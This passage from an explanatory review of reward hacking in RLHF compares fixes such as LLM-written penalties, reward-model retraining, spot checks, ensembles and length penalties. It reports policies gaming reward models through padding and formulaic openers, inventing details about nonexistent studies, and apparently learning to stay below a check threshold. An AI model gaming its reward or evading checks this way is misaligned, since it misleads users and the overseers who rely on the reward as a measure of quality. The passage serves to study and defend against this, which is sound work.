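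GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have inflated the result. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Averaged over the late checkpoints, the penalties' advantage was 0.45 points according to GLM 5.2, 0.46 according to Kimi-K3 and 0.64 according to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Since all three judges found an advantage, self-preference is unlikely to explain the counselling result. Only GLM 5.2 scored the creative writing, so those scores deserve less confidence.

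About half of the counselling advantage comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. Late in training, the penalised policy scored 3.66 on it and the ordinary policy scored 2.52. The other half was spread over the remaining four criteria, with gains ranging from 0.19 points on clinical accuracy and competence (3.73 against 3.54) to 0.35 points.

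### What the policies learned to do

The counselling policy trained on the reward model alone went from almost never opening a reply with "Okay" to doing so about 60% of the time. With Dynalize, the opening became more common in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered it. The method is limited because GLM 5.2 can penalise a hack only after it becomes common enough to appear in a small sample.

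In creative writing, the policy trained without penalties converged on a single theme. By the end of training, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Repeated patterns also appeared in the reasoning the policy writes before its answer, although the reward model scores only the answer.

The judge checked replies to 1,000 held-out counselling conversations for all 20 behaviours that Dynalize had found. More than 90% of the ordinary policy's replies showed at least one. Its replies averaged more than four, compared with fewer than two for the penalised policy. The penalised policy had trained against the same judge, so part of the drop may come from learning phrasings that the judge misses. Some of the behaviours, such as "over-elaborate mirroring" of what a patient said, are also a matter of opinion, unlike opening a reply with "Okay", which anyone can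 count.

Several of these behaviours are harmless in a single reply, and some are useful. For example, a patient may want to know why a breathing exercise works. If the judge flags good explanations along with padding, the policy learns to avoid both, and the loss might not show in the average MindEval score. Baldo and colleagues also gave the MindEval judge a version of its instructions that included guidelines on length, which may favour a policy that has learned to be brief.

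Showing the reward model the policy's earlier replies did not solve the problem either. In another counselling experiment, the policy held conversations of up to four turns with a simulated patient, and the reward model was given the conversation up to each reply, so it could in principle have scored a reply lower for opening with "Okay" for the third time. The MindEval score still rose and then fell with the reward model alone, but stayed high when penalties were added.

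### Retraining on the same behaviours

Dynalize also produces a list of exploits and many examples of each, which is most of what a developer needs to correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues used these to test retraining on the counselling task.

Each new preference pair consisted of two answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer triggered no penalties and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model. The rejected answer triggered at least one penalty. The new reward model was trained on about 15,000 of these pairs plus the roughly 30,000 examples used to train the original. Accuracy on the reward model's test set hardly changed, from 78.48% before retraining to 78.61% after.

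Baldo and colleagues then trained a policy on the new reward model alone. MindEval rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing, as had happened with the original reward model. Adding Dynalize led to better MindEval performance than the new reward model alone. They report these results as curves without giving the scores, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. They conclude that a policy is likely to find other exploits even after developers correct specific biases, and that penalties take fewer resources because developers don't have to retrain the reward model or restart the policy.

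The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that one round of retraining with these pairs did not prevent reward hacking. Retraining may still have helped by raising the peak, delaying the decline or making it shallower.

The unchanged test accuracy shows that the new pairs did not make the reward model worse at judging ordinary answers, but it is little evidence of whether they corrected the hacks. A better test of that would measure how often the new model scores the clean answer above the hacked one on pairs the old model ranked wrongly.

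Many of the new pairs may have had little effect on the reward model. If the 75th percentile refers to answers to the same prompt, three-quarters of them score below it. Unless penalized answers were heavily concentrated at the top, the original reward model would already have ranked most of the new pairs correctly. Only pairs in which the hacked answer scored higher would contain an error for training to correct.

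Selecting the preferred answers by their old scores also favours any bias that raised those scores but was not on the penalty list, so the new reward model would learn that bias again. The penalty list may also have introduced a bias. Most of its entries penalise extra text, so a very short reply is unlikely to trigger any of them. One of the exploits found with the new reward model was closing a conversation with a fragment such as "Night." or "Talk soon." The retraining may have overcorrected, much as Fein and colleagues suspect efforts to remove length bias did in newer reward models.

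### Old hacks that returned and new ones that replaced them

Quality could have fallen again for two reasons. The retrained reward model might still reward the old hacks, in which case better training pairs could fix it. Or it might have stopped rewarding them while the policy found new ones, which would mean that even a successful repair would work only temporarily.

At least six of the 15 behaviours that Baldo and colleagues list for the new reward model closely match one of the 20 they list for the original. This suggests a mixture of old and new exploits, though they describe the new model's exploits as mostly different.

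| With the original reward model | With the retrained reward model |
|---|---|
| Several questions in one reply | Several questions in one reply; one question expanded into a chain |
| Long restatement of the patient's words before a question | Two entries for the same habit |
| A menu of options to choose from | Multiple-choice options inside a question |
| Over-explaining the clinical reason for a suggestion | Over-explaining the clinical reason for raising a topic |
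| No close match | Very short replies; empty sign-offs; praising the patient's insight as "useful"; asking about an exercise before the patient has tried it |

Both lists include behaviours that GLM 5.2 noticed under at least two prompts, but they do not show how common each behaviour was. Asking several questions at once could have been frequent under the original reward model and rare under the new one, and still appear on both lists. Separating the two failures would require counting the 20 original behaviours in answers from the policy trained on the new reward model alone. If they had become rare while quality still fell, the policy had replaced its hacks, but if they were still common, the retraining had not worked. The same counts would show whether penalties and retraining suppressed the original hacks equally, which a fair comparison of quality requires.

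Some overlap is also likely because GLM 5.2's instructions list padding, stacked questions and formulaic openers as typical hacks. Stacked questions appeared on all three counselling lists, including the one from the multi-turn experiment. The reward models may have favoured them each time, but GLM 5.2 had also been told to look for them.

### A single repair against repeated repairs

The biggest imbalance between the two fixes is how often they could be updated. New exploits also appeared under Dynalize, which added its twentieth counselling penalty at step 187 of 200. The reward model was corrected only once, before training. A more even test would train another policy with the original 20 penalties fixed from the start. If quality fell in that run too, the advantage would come from updating the fix during training rather than from using penalties.

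The two fixes also used different information. A language model checked each of the penalised policy's roughly 100,000 training answers, while the retrained reward model had to generalise from 15,000 pairs. Part of the benefit attributed to penalties may therefore come from having a capable second judge, though this may not matter to a developer, who cares about the total result.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give retraining a better chance. They train a separate policy to find answers that their reward model scores highly but a second reward model scores very low. They then pair each answer with an ordinary one that the first model had wrongly ranked below it. Every new pair therefore corrects an apparent error, which was not a requirement for the pairs in the counselling experiment. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the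 original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and policies could train for three times as many steps as with conventional reward models before they showed reward hacking. This shows only that one search method found no more exploits, and hacking could still return. But the improvement is substantial, and it took far fewer pairs than Baldo and colleagues added.

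Other work also finds that a repaired reward can help a newly trained policy. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters against ordinary and adversarially trained reward models. A language-model judge preferred the policies trained against the adversarially trained reward models, and these policies also drifted less from their starting point. Stronger adversarial training reduced the drift further but made no significant difference to the judge's preferences.

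How long a repair lasts may depend on how much the policy was trained while developers were repairing the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this in simulated control tasks, without language models. Policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards performed almost optimally in traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The researchers recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair.

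New exploits also replace blocked ones when developers keep adding rules. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in 72 simulated institutions, where it proposed strategies under written regulations. After each round, the researchers turned successful exploits into new rules, and any later strategy that broke one earned no reward. The model kept finding loopholes. Many rules blocked only a particular version of an exploit, so the model could use the same underlying mechanism in another form.

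This setting encouraged replacement more than ordinary training does, because the policy could read the growing list of rules and a strategy earned a bonus for beating the best earlier result. In Dynalize, the policy doesn't see the penalties, and the reward model gives no bonus for novelty. Even so, the experiment suggests that replacement is not a weakness of retraining alone. A penalty also covers only the behaviour its wording describes.

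Developers can add a penalty in the middle of a run, whereas retraining the reward model takes new data and usually a new policy run. The evidence that penalties also preserve more quality than retraining is weak. The direct comparison covers one task, with apparently one run per condition. Four of its five authors work at Sword Health, and outsiders cannot repeat it because the clinical conversations and the reward model are private. A retraining experiment on the creative-writing task would be a useful check, since its prompts and reward model are public.

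### Removing or penalising the hacking part of a reward

Another method, from February 2026, repairs the reward after training by first inferring it from the trained policy. The optimal policy multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by e^R, where R is the reward divided by β. Comparing the two models' probabilities therefore gives R, up to a constant for each prompt.

To estimate R, the researchers show a network one answer from the trained policy and four from the SFT model, and train it to recognise which is which. The probability it gives to answer i is

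e^(R_i) / Σ e^(R_j),

with the sum running over all five answers. When they tried this with five known reward models, the recovered scores ranked answers much as the originals did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. New policies trained on the recovered rewards kept almost the same general skills as the policies trained on the originals, averaging 53.7% against 54.1% on MMLU and 42.4% against 42.7% on GSM8K.

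The researchers then split the recovered score into contributions from many features of an answer. They use a small set of labelled hacks, typically 100 to 500, to find the features that contribute unusually much to the scores of hacked answers. Those features form the hacking part of the reward, and the rest form the clean part. For a length-biased reward, they found 22 hacking features, including restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. The method is a broader version of Fein and colleagues' edit, which removed a single direction for verbosity.

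The researchers tried four repairs. The first three were training a policy on only the clean part of the reward, subtracting a penalty for the hacking part, and capping the hacking part. The fourth, distillation, needs no further reinforcement learning. It samples 16 answers per prompt from the hacked policy, picks the one with the most clean reward and the least hacking, and fine-tunes the policy on the picked answers that pass a filter.

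The table covers three test settings. The gold reward column is for a synthetic task with a known true reward. The next two columns are for a length-biased reward, and show the share of answers that are both longer and worse than an alternative, then the win rate at equal length. The last two columns are for a reward that encouraged too much caution, and show how often the policy refused harmless and harmful requests.

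| Training | Gold reward | Longer and worse (%) | Win rate (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Harmful refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, original reward | 3.52 | 42 | 50.0 | 23.4 | 89.8 |
| Higher KL penalty | 3.78 | 35 | 54.8 | 18.2 | 88.2 |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 32 | 56.2 | 16.8 | 89.0 |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 21 | 63.5 | 10.8 | 90.8 |
| Hacking part penalised | 4.38 | 16 | 67.2 | 8.2 | 91.2 |
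| Hacking part limited | 4.35 | 15 | 68.5 | 8.8 | 90.9 |
| Distillation | 4.12 | 24 | 71.8 | 11.5 | 90.2 |

All four repairs reduced hacking and improved quality in every setting. The researchers reported that the method as a whole reduced general capability by no more than 3%. Distillation had the best win rate at equal length but left more hacking than the other three. It took 5 to 10 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 to 50 for each of the others.

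The comparison between removing the hacking part and penalising it is the most relevant here, because both repairs use the same information about what counts as a hack. Penalising it did better on all five measures. When developers remove the hacking part, the policy neither gains nor loses from the hack, and any hacking features they missed can still reward the policy. ODIN has the same weakness with length. A penalty makes the policy lose reward for the hack, which can offset some of the reward from features that nobody identified.

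The lead over the KL and length penalties is less certain. The researchers ran each penalty at a single strength, so a better setting might have narrowed the gap. Unlike the penalties, the four repairs also need labelled examples of the hack, so a developer cannot use the repairs against a new exploit until someone has found and labelled some examples.

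## Audits, length penalties, ensembles and better reward models in one testbed

The experiments so far used different policies, reward models and judges, so we cannot use their results to rank the fixes. Two linked preprints, largely from the same research group, come closer to a ranking because they test many fixes on the same small policies. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared a length penalty, an ensemble, larger preference datasets and spot checks by a stronger reward model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, altered the reward model in controlled ways and tried to predict how each change would affect the policy.

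### The testbed

The policies are open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. Wang, Du and colleagues trained the Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a KL coefficient of 0.005. They used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), sampling eight answers to each prompt and comparing each answer's reward with the average of the other seven. Unlike standard GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

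The gold reward is the average score of two stronger reward models from the public Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The same two models labelled the preference pairs used to train the proxy reward models. Some of the repairs use the gold reward during training, which makes it a poor measure of their quality. The main measure is therefore each policy's win rate against the SFT model on 300 prompts, as judged by two separate Gemma 4 models that compared each pair of answers in both orders.

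Two further quantities describe the hack. With both rewards on a common scale, the rent of an answer is

rent = proxy reward − gold reward.

The capture index is the share of the policy's gain in proxy reward that the gold reward does not back:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward).

If training raises the proxy reward by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, rent grows by 0.8 and the capture index is 0.4. The index is negative when the gold reward rises more than the proxy.

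Without any repair, the capture index ended between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the policy and the reward model. Gold reward levelled off instead of falling. In the setup used to compare repairs, it finished 0.03 standard deviations below its smoothed peak, which is close to what noise alone would produce. A repair can therefore lose more gold reward relative to the unrepaired policy here than in experiments where that policy collapsed.

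The hacks were still serious in one respect. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details when answering 97% to 100% of questions about studies, laws and other things that do not exist. Policies trained against the Llama reward model learned to dodge factual questions.

### Repairs compared on one policy

Wang, Du and colleagues tried the repairs on a Qwen policy with a Qwen reward model trained on 3,000 pairs. The table gives averages at step 600 over three runs each, except for the length penalty, the ensemble and the full gold reward, which had two each. The "fine" column is explained below.

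| Repair | Answers checked (%) | Fine | Win rate (%) | Gold reward | Capture index | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 66.6 | 1.67 | 0.41 | 424 |
| Length penalty | 0 | – | 60.4 | 1.27 | 0.60 | 152 |
| Minimum of two reward models | 0 | – | 61.4 | 1.78 | 0.22 | 728 |
| Random checks | 5 | 0 | 68.0 | 1.73 | 0.37 | 423 |
| Random checks | 2 | 50 | 67.2 | 1.72 | 0.20 | 479 |
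| Random checks | 5 | 20 | 70.9 | 1.71 | 0.21 | 416 |
| Random checks | 20 | 5 | 71.4 | 1.90 | 0.11 | 504 |
| Targeted checks | 8.2 | 20 | 73.1 | 1.67 | 0.05 | 470 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100 | 0 | 75.7 | 2.24 | −0.26 | 525 |

Three of these repairs suppressed the hack almost equally but left very different quality. Checking 2% of answers, checking 5% with a fine, and taking the minimum of two reward models all ended with a capture index between 0.20 and 0.22, with win rates of 67.2%, 70.9% and 61.4% respectively. The comparison is imperfect because the checks feed gold reward into training, which lowers the index directly, while the ensemble never uses the gold reward.

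### Checking a share of the answers

In these runs, a checked answer earns its gold reward instead of its proxy reward. For example, an answer with a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.5 earns 2 if unchecked and 0.5 if checked. Most runs also subtract a fine. Wang, Du and colleagues set the fine to 1 divided by the share of answers checked, so the fine was smaller when checks were more frequent.

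Frequent checks with small fines worked better than rare checks with large ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in frequency, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Checking 2% of answers halved the capture index but barely improved the win rate. Large fines probably made training erratic, since a few fined answers dominated each update. The most negative advantage was −28.7 with the largest fine, compared with −7.5 with the smallest and −1.3 without checks.

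The fine itself seems to account for most of the benefit. Checking 5% of answers raised the win rate by 1.4 points without a fine and by 4.3 points with one. Similarly, penalising the hacking part of a recovered reward worked better than removing it.

Targeted checks went to answers on which the Qwen and Llama reward models disagreed most. They led to the highest win rate of any partial checking, but they used gold scores on 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%, because the two reward models disagreed more as the policy drifted. Per thousand checks, random and targeted checking raised the win rate by about the same amount (0.28 and 0.26 points). The researchers also found tentative evidence that a policy can learn to stay just below a fixed threshold for checks.

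Replacing the proxy with the gold reward for every answer raised the win rate by 9.1 points. Targeted checks gained 6.5 of those points while scoring only about one answer in twelve, but they require a better scorer during training. Their success is therefore little evidence about how well transformations such as LSC work, since those add no information about which answers are good.

### Why the length penalty lowered quality

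The length penalty shortened answers from 424 tokens to 152, but it gave the lowest win rate and gold reward in the table. The policy was still better than the SFT model, keeping 10.4 of the 16.6 percentage points by which the unrepaired policy's win rate exceeded 50%.

Part of the loss comes from how Wang, Du and colleagues chose the penalty. They ran 150-step pilots to find a strength that would keep answers near the SFT model's length of about 240 tokens. A strength of 1 gave 272 tokens and a strength of 3 gave 116, so they chose 1.3, which gave 230. But over 600 steps, 1.3 pushed answers far below the SFT length. A weaker penalty might have removed the extra length without cutting useful content, but they ran only 1.3 for the full 600 steps.

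Length was also a small part of the problem, accounting for about 22% of the rent that training had added in the unrepaired Qwen runs. Doubling an answer's length was associated with about 0.12 standard deviations more proxy reward and 0.04 more gold reward, so longer answers were overvalued but also somewhat better. A per-token penalty does little to discourage inventing a confident detail, because doing so takes only a few words.

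The policy may also have started using other exploits. The capture indices and the SFT model's starting gold reward of about 0.48 give an estimated gain in proxy reward of roughly 2 standard deviations, both with and without the penalty. The penalised policy therefore seems to have raised the proxy reward about as much as the unpenalised one with about a third of the tokens, but its gain in gold reward was a third smaller.

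The loss could therefore come from an excessive penalty or from a shift to another bias, such as the overconfidence in Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment. Telling the two apart requires measuring other features of the trained policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without being replaced or overcorrected.

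The length penalty reduced quality according to both the judges and the gold reward. The judges could have exaggerated the loss if they favoured long answers, but the ensemble's answers were the longest in the table and also had a low win rate.

### Two reward models can share a bias

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common rules for combining them: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If two reward models give a hacked answer scores of 2 and 0, the mean is 1, the minimum is 0, and the mean minus half the variance is 0.5. If both models score the hack at 2, all three rules return 2, so the ensemble offers no protection.

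*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that reward models can make the same errors on the answers that optimisation reaches, even when they use different random seeds or models.

The ensemble in the testbed used the lower of the scores from a Qwen and a Llama reward model. The Qwen policy's answers grew from 224 to 420 tokens when it was trained against the Qwen reward model alone, and from 218 to 847 when it was trained against the Llama one alone. Training against either reward model thus encouraged longer answers, and answers reached 728 tokens with the ensemble. Training cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, so some may have been incomplete.

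With the ensemble, gold reward rose from 1.67 to 1.78, but the win rate fell by 5.2 points. A developer who had only the gold reward would have called the ensemble a modest success. The ensemble's two runs differed more in win rate than the runs of any other repair, but the reported spread implies that both finished below the average without a repair. This result comes from one rule and one pair of small reward models, so it is weak evidence against ensembles in general.

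### More preference data

Wang, Du and colleagues also trained reward models on larger sets of preference pairs. They tested these reward models by best-of-64 selection, in which a reward model scores 64 answers from the SFT model and selects the highest-scoring one. Averaged over all nine combinations of policy family and reward-model family, the capture index fell steadily as the number of preference pairs increased.

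| Preference pairs | Capture index at best-of-64 | Range across policy families |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 0.37–0.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 0.22–0.27 |
| 80,000 | 0.17 | 0.15–0.18 |

Sixteen times as much data cut the unbacked share of the gain by more than half. Whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family changed the index by no more than 2.7 percentage points.

Best-of-64 selection is much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning. It moves the answer distribution by a KL divergence of at most 3.2, while the trained Qwen policies reached 112 to 119. A reward model could rank ordinary SFT answers well and still fail on the more unusual answers that a trained policy writes. Testing this requires training a policy on the better reward models, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues later did.

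### Forecasting an edit from a few thousand answers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what an edit to the reward would do before paying for a training run. Their forecast for a feature f, such as the number of headers in an answer, is

change in the average of f ≈ κ · E[Cov(f, Δr)].

Here Δr is an answer's new reward minus its old reward. The covariance is over different answers to the same prompt, and E averages it over prompts. The constant κ depends on how far training moves the policy. The formula holds because, in a small policy update, answers whose reward rose become slightly more likely, and any feature that tends to appear in them becomes more common too.

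Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt equally often, and a better reward model changes their scores by exactly their quality.

| Answer | Headers | Quality | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The average number of headers is 2 and the average change in score is 0. The covariance between them is

[(−2)(−1) + (−2)(0) + (2)(0) + (2)(1)] / 4 = 1.

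The covariance between quality and the change in score is 0.5. With κ = 0.1, the forecast is therefore 0.1 more headers and 0.05 more quality. The new reward model doesn't reward headers themselves, but they become more common because the best answer has them and the worst doesn't.

Another way to predict the effect is to delete a feature from an answer and see how much the score drops. In the example, deleting the headers would not affect the change in score, so this method would predict no change in headers. It measures how much a feature adds to the score by itself and misses features that accompany higher-scoring content.

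The covariance forecast needs only samples from the current policy and two scores for each answer. About 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts are enough. The forecast works for a penalty, a transformation or a retrained reward model, because each gives every answer a new reward.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also applied the forecast retrospectively to 13 repairs from the earlier testbed, using rent and gold reward in place of a feature. It ranked the repairs accurately by their effect on rent, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 during the first 150 steps. The correlations for gold reward were only 0.28 to 0.51, so the forecast was much better at predicting which repairs would suppress the hack than which would preserve quality.

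### Edits that looked good early and failed later

For a stricter test, the researchers deliberately altered the reward model and committed to their forecasts before training. They retrained it on its original 3,000 pairs plus about 3,000 new ones. Most of the new pairs compared an answer with a copy that lacked one feature: headers and bold type, list markers, a closing summary, or a list of resources. By changing the labels, they could raise or lower the reward for each feature separately. They also trained a control model on the same pairs, with labels that reproduced the old scores.

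They then trained six 600-step policies for another 200 steps each, once with the control and once with each of eight altered reward models, for a total of 54 runs. With two of the edits, which raised the reward for summaries and lowered it for headers, answers kept growing until 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit. The researchers excluded these two edits from the main analysis, as their plan required.

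For the other six edits, the covariance forecast got the direction right in all 20 cases where it predicted the same direction for every starting policy. It explained 82% of the measured changes in headers, lists and length, compared with 50% for the deletion method. Most of the difference came from length, where the forecast explained 84% of the changes and the deletion method explained 7%.

Rent was harder to predict. The next table shows changes relative to the control, averaged over the six starting policies. The signs show whether the edit raised (+) or lowered (−) the reward for a feature.

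| Edit | Rent, steps 20–30 | Rent, steps 160–200 | Gold reward, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers −, lists +, summaries −, resources + | −0.029 | +0.232 | −0.220 |
| Headers −, lists −, summaries − | −0.008 | +0.106 | −0.118 |
| Headers +, lists +, summaries − | −0.006 | +0.160 | −0.184 |
| Headers +, lists +, summaries +, resources + | −0.001 | +0.004 | −0.024 |
| Headers +, lists −, summaries + | +0.023 | +0.070 | −0.064 |
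| Headers +, lists −, summaries −, resources + | +0.024 | +0.100 | −0.104 |

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the edits almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by step 200 the correlation had fallen to −0.77. The edit that reduced rent most at first increased it most in the end, so anyone choosing between these reward models based on a 30-step trial would have picked the worst one.

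The first two edits are also a small test of retraining a reward model against a specific behaviour. Lowering the reward for headers reduced them by 1.72 and 1.45 standard deviations, but answers became longer by 1.54 and 1.28 standard deviations, and gold reward fell below the control's. Both edits would have passed the usual check, which counts only the target behaviour.

Headers may not have been much of a hack. When the researchers deleted headers and bold type from answers, the proxy reward fell by 0.17 standard deviations and the gold reward by 0.31. By the gold measure, the original reward model undervalued them, and lowering their reward made that error larger. When the researchers also deleted list markers, the proxy reward fell by 0.49 and the gold reward by 0.22. The original reward model therefore overvalued formatting as a whole but not headers alone, so the effect of a correction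 depends on which part of the formatting it targets.

The reversal also appeared when the researchers equalised the spread of the altered rewards and when they switched from RLOO to GRPO, so it is probably not an artifact of reward scale or of one algorithm. Its cause is less clear. Rent rose most in the policies that had moved furthest from their starting point, and policies moved furthest when the edit lowered the reward for headers, which were already common. In a follow-up that raised and lowered the reward for formatting by equal amounts, the policy again moved further after the decrease in every comparison. However, gold reward did not fall as that distance grew, so distance alone does not explain the lost quality.

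### Three real upgrades

Replacing the reward model with a better-trained one gave much better results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues continued training three of the policies with either the original reward model or one of three replacements: a Llama model trained on 20,000 pairs, a Qwen model trained on 20,000, and a Qwen model trained on 80,000. Rent fell and gold reward rose under every replacement, and the replacements ranked in the same order at step 200 as at the start. Every change was in the same direction in the runs from the other three starting policies.

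The Qwen model trained on 80,000 pairs helped most. After 200 steps, rent was 0.38 standard deviations lower than with the original reward model and gold reward was 0.27 higher. The Llama model helped least, lowering rent by 0.14 and raising gold reward by 0.07.

Formatting and length also rose under all three upgrades, in line with the covariance forecast. A developer who counted only headers or tokens would have concluded that hacking was getting worse, even though the gold measure was improving. The four-answer example shows how headers can become more common without being directly rewarded. When a feature sometimes accompanies good answers, developers therefore need to measure quality as well as count the feature.

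The gold reward favours these upgrades because the two Skywork models behind it also labelled the pairs on which the replacements trained. A model trained on more of their labels should match their scores more closely, including any bias toward long or heavily formatted answers. Gold reward and judged win rates had already conflicted for the ensemble, and the results for the upgrades include gold reward and rent but not judged win rates.

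With that caution, moving to 80,000 pairs raised gold reward about as much as frequent checks did. The gain was 0.27 after 200 steps, compared with 0.23 after 600 steps when 20% of answers were checked. The two approaches also used broadly similar numbers of gold scores, at least 80,000 for the preference data and about 61,000 for the checks. The runs started from different points, and the checks rewarded gold scores directly, so the figures do not show which approach is better. But a developer can reuse a better reward model for other policies, while each new run needs its own checks.

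These results also qualify Baldo and colleagues' finding that one round of retraining did not prevent reward hacking. The new preference pairs in that retraining targeted a list of known exploits. In this testbed, narrow edits to individual features lowered gold reward, while broader preference data raised it. However, the researchers made the narrow edits as experimental tools and did not design them to be the best available repairs.

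### Changing β, and stopping short of the optimum

The comparison of repairs has no row for a higher KL penalty, because *Rent-Seeking Language Models* gives no win rates for its runs at other values of β. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did measure how β affects the response to an edit. They raised the reward for headers and lists and trained from three starting policies for 400 steps at each of three values of β. The table shows how many more formatting elements per answer the edit eventually produced than the control at the same β. The time constant is how long the policy took to make about 63% of that change.

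| β | Eventual extra formatting | Time constant (steps) | Initial growth per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

Formatting initially rose at about the same rate at every β, but a higher penalty made the rise stop sooner and at a lower level. A short trial could therefore make β appear to have no effect.

The formula for the KL-regularised optimum implies that a small edit eventually produces a change proportional to 1/β. Cutting β from 0.01 to 0.0025 should have quadrupled the extra formatting, but it increased only 1.9-fold. Overall, the response stopped at about half the predicted level. The curves fit a model in which the effective coefficient is β + 0.0065, as if training added its own KL penalty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that finite step sizes or limits on each update could have this effect. Something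 similar may explain why the LSC policies hacked less than the formula suggests.

That extra restraint is not dependable. The follow-up tested equal increases and decreases in the reward for formatting, at β values of 0.00125, 0.005 and 0.02. The curves again fitted an additional penalty after an increase, though a smaller one of about 0.003, but fitted none after a decrease. At β = 0.02, the policy removed about 90% of the amount of formatting that the optimum implies, and at β = 0.00125 every answer eventually ran to the length limit.

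A stronger KL penalty limited the damage from these edits. At β = 0.02, gold reward ended within 0.02 standard deviations of the control's after either edit. At β = 0.00125, it was 0.13 lower after the increase and 0.48 lower after the decrease. A stronger penalty would presumably also shrink the gains from a better reward model, so a developer who upgrades the reward model while keeping β high may see little benefit.

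## Refitting and debiasing the reward model: gains and side effects

The reward-model upgrades in the testbed came from larger preference datasets, which take a lot of labelling. Developers can also refit a reward model to the policy's current answers, or train it against particular biases, with few or no new labels. Some of these methods have produced large gains in quality, but most also change how the policy trains, so the reward model may account for only part of the gains.

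### Why a reward model loses accuracy during training

Developers usually fit the reward model to pairs of SFT answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why the reward model then becomes less accurate as the policy changes during RL. A reward model of limited capacity cannot reproduce human preferences everywhere, so fitting makes it most accurate on the answers that the SFT model produces often. The policy later produces different answers, for which other weights would fit better. Collecting more SFT pairs doesn't solve this, because they only give a more precise estimate of the weights that best fit SFT answers.

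In an invented example, answers are 100, 200 or 300 tokens long, with true qualities of 1, 2 and 1.5, and the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per token. The SFT model produces the three lengths 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, and after some training the policy produces them 10%, 40% and 50% of the time. Pairs of equal length give this reward model no training signal, and the other pairs occur as follows.

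| Lengths compared | Better answer | Share of SFT pairs | Share of policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 200 | 40% | 8% |
| 200 and 300 | 200 | 8% | 40% |
| 100 and 300 | 300 | 10% | 10% |

The best fit to the SFT pairs adds about 1.7 points per 100 tokens. It wrongly ranks 300-token answers above 200-token ones, but this hardly matters until the policy mostly writes answers of those lengths. The best fit to the policy's pairs subtracts about 0.3 points per 100 tokens. That reward model would be inaccurate for a policy that still wrote 100-token answers, so refitting changes which lengths the reward model scores accurately and leaves errors at others.

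### Reweighting the old labels

Asking people to compare the policy's new answers would provide the right pairs, but at a price. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama's method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), reuses the old comparisons and gives each pair a weight:

w = [π(chosen) · π(rejected)] / [π_SFT(chosen) · π_SFT(rejected)],

where π is the current policy. In the example, the pairs of 200 and 300 tokens get a weight of 5 and those of 100 and 200 tokens a weight of 0.2. The weighted SFT pairs then have the same proportions as the policy's pairs.

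Large weights make the fit less reliable because a few rare pairs dominate it. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove is proportional to the largest possible weight. For a typical reward model, a tenfold increase in that weight would require about 100 times as many pairs to keep the same guarantee. Reweighting also can't add missing comparisons. The formula is always defined because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, but a hack that appears in none of the collected pairs has no label to reweight.

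The full weights worked well in a toy task with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model. Each refit restored the reward model's accuracy near the current policy. The policy came close to the optimum after three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled.

For language models, the researchers flattened the weights to

w = [p / (0.9 · p_SFT + 0.1 · p)]^0.001,

where p and p_SFT are the probabilities of the two answers together under the policy and the SFT model. The part in brackets cannot exceed 10, so the weight cannot exceed 1.0023. A pair that has become e^100 times less likely still gets a weight of 0.90. The refitted reward model therefore trains on almost the same data, in almost the same proportions, as the original.

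### Large gains, mostly from moving the KL reference

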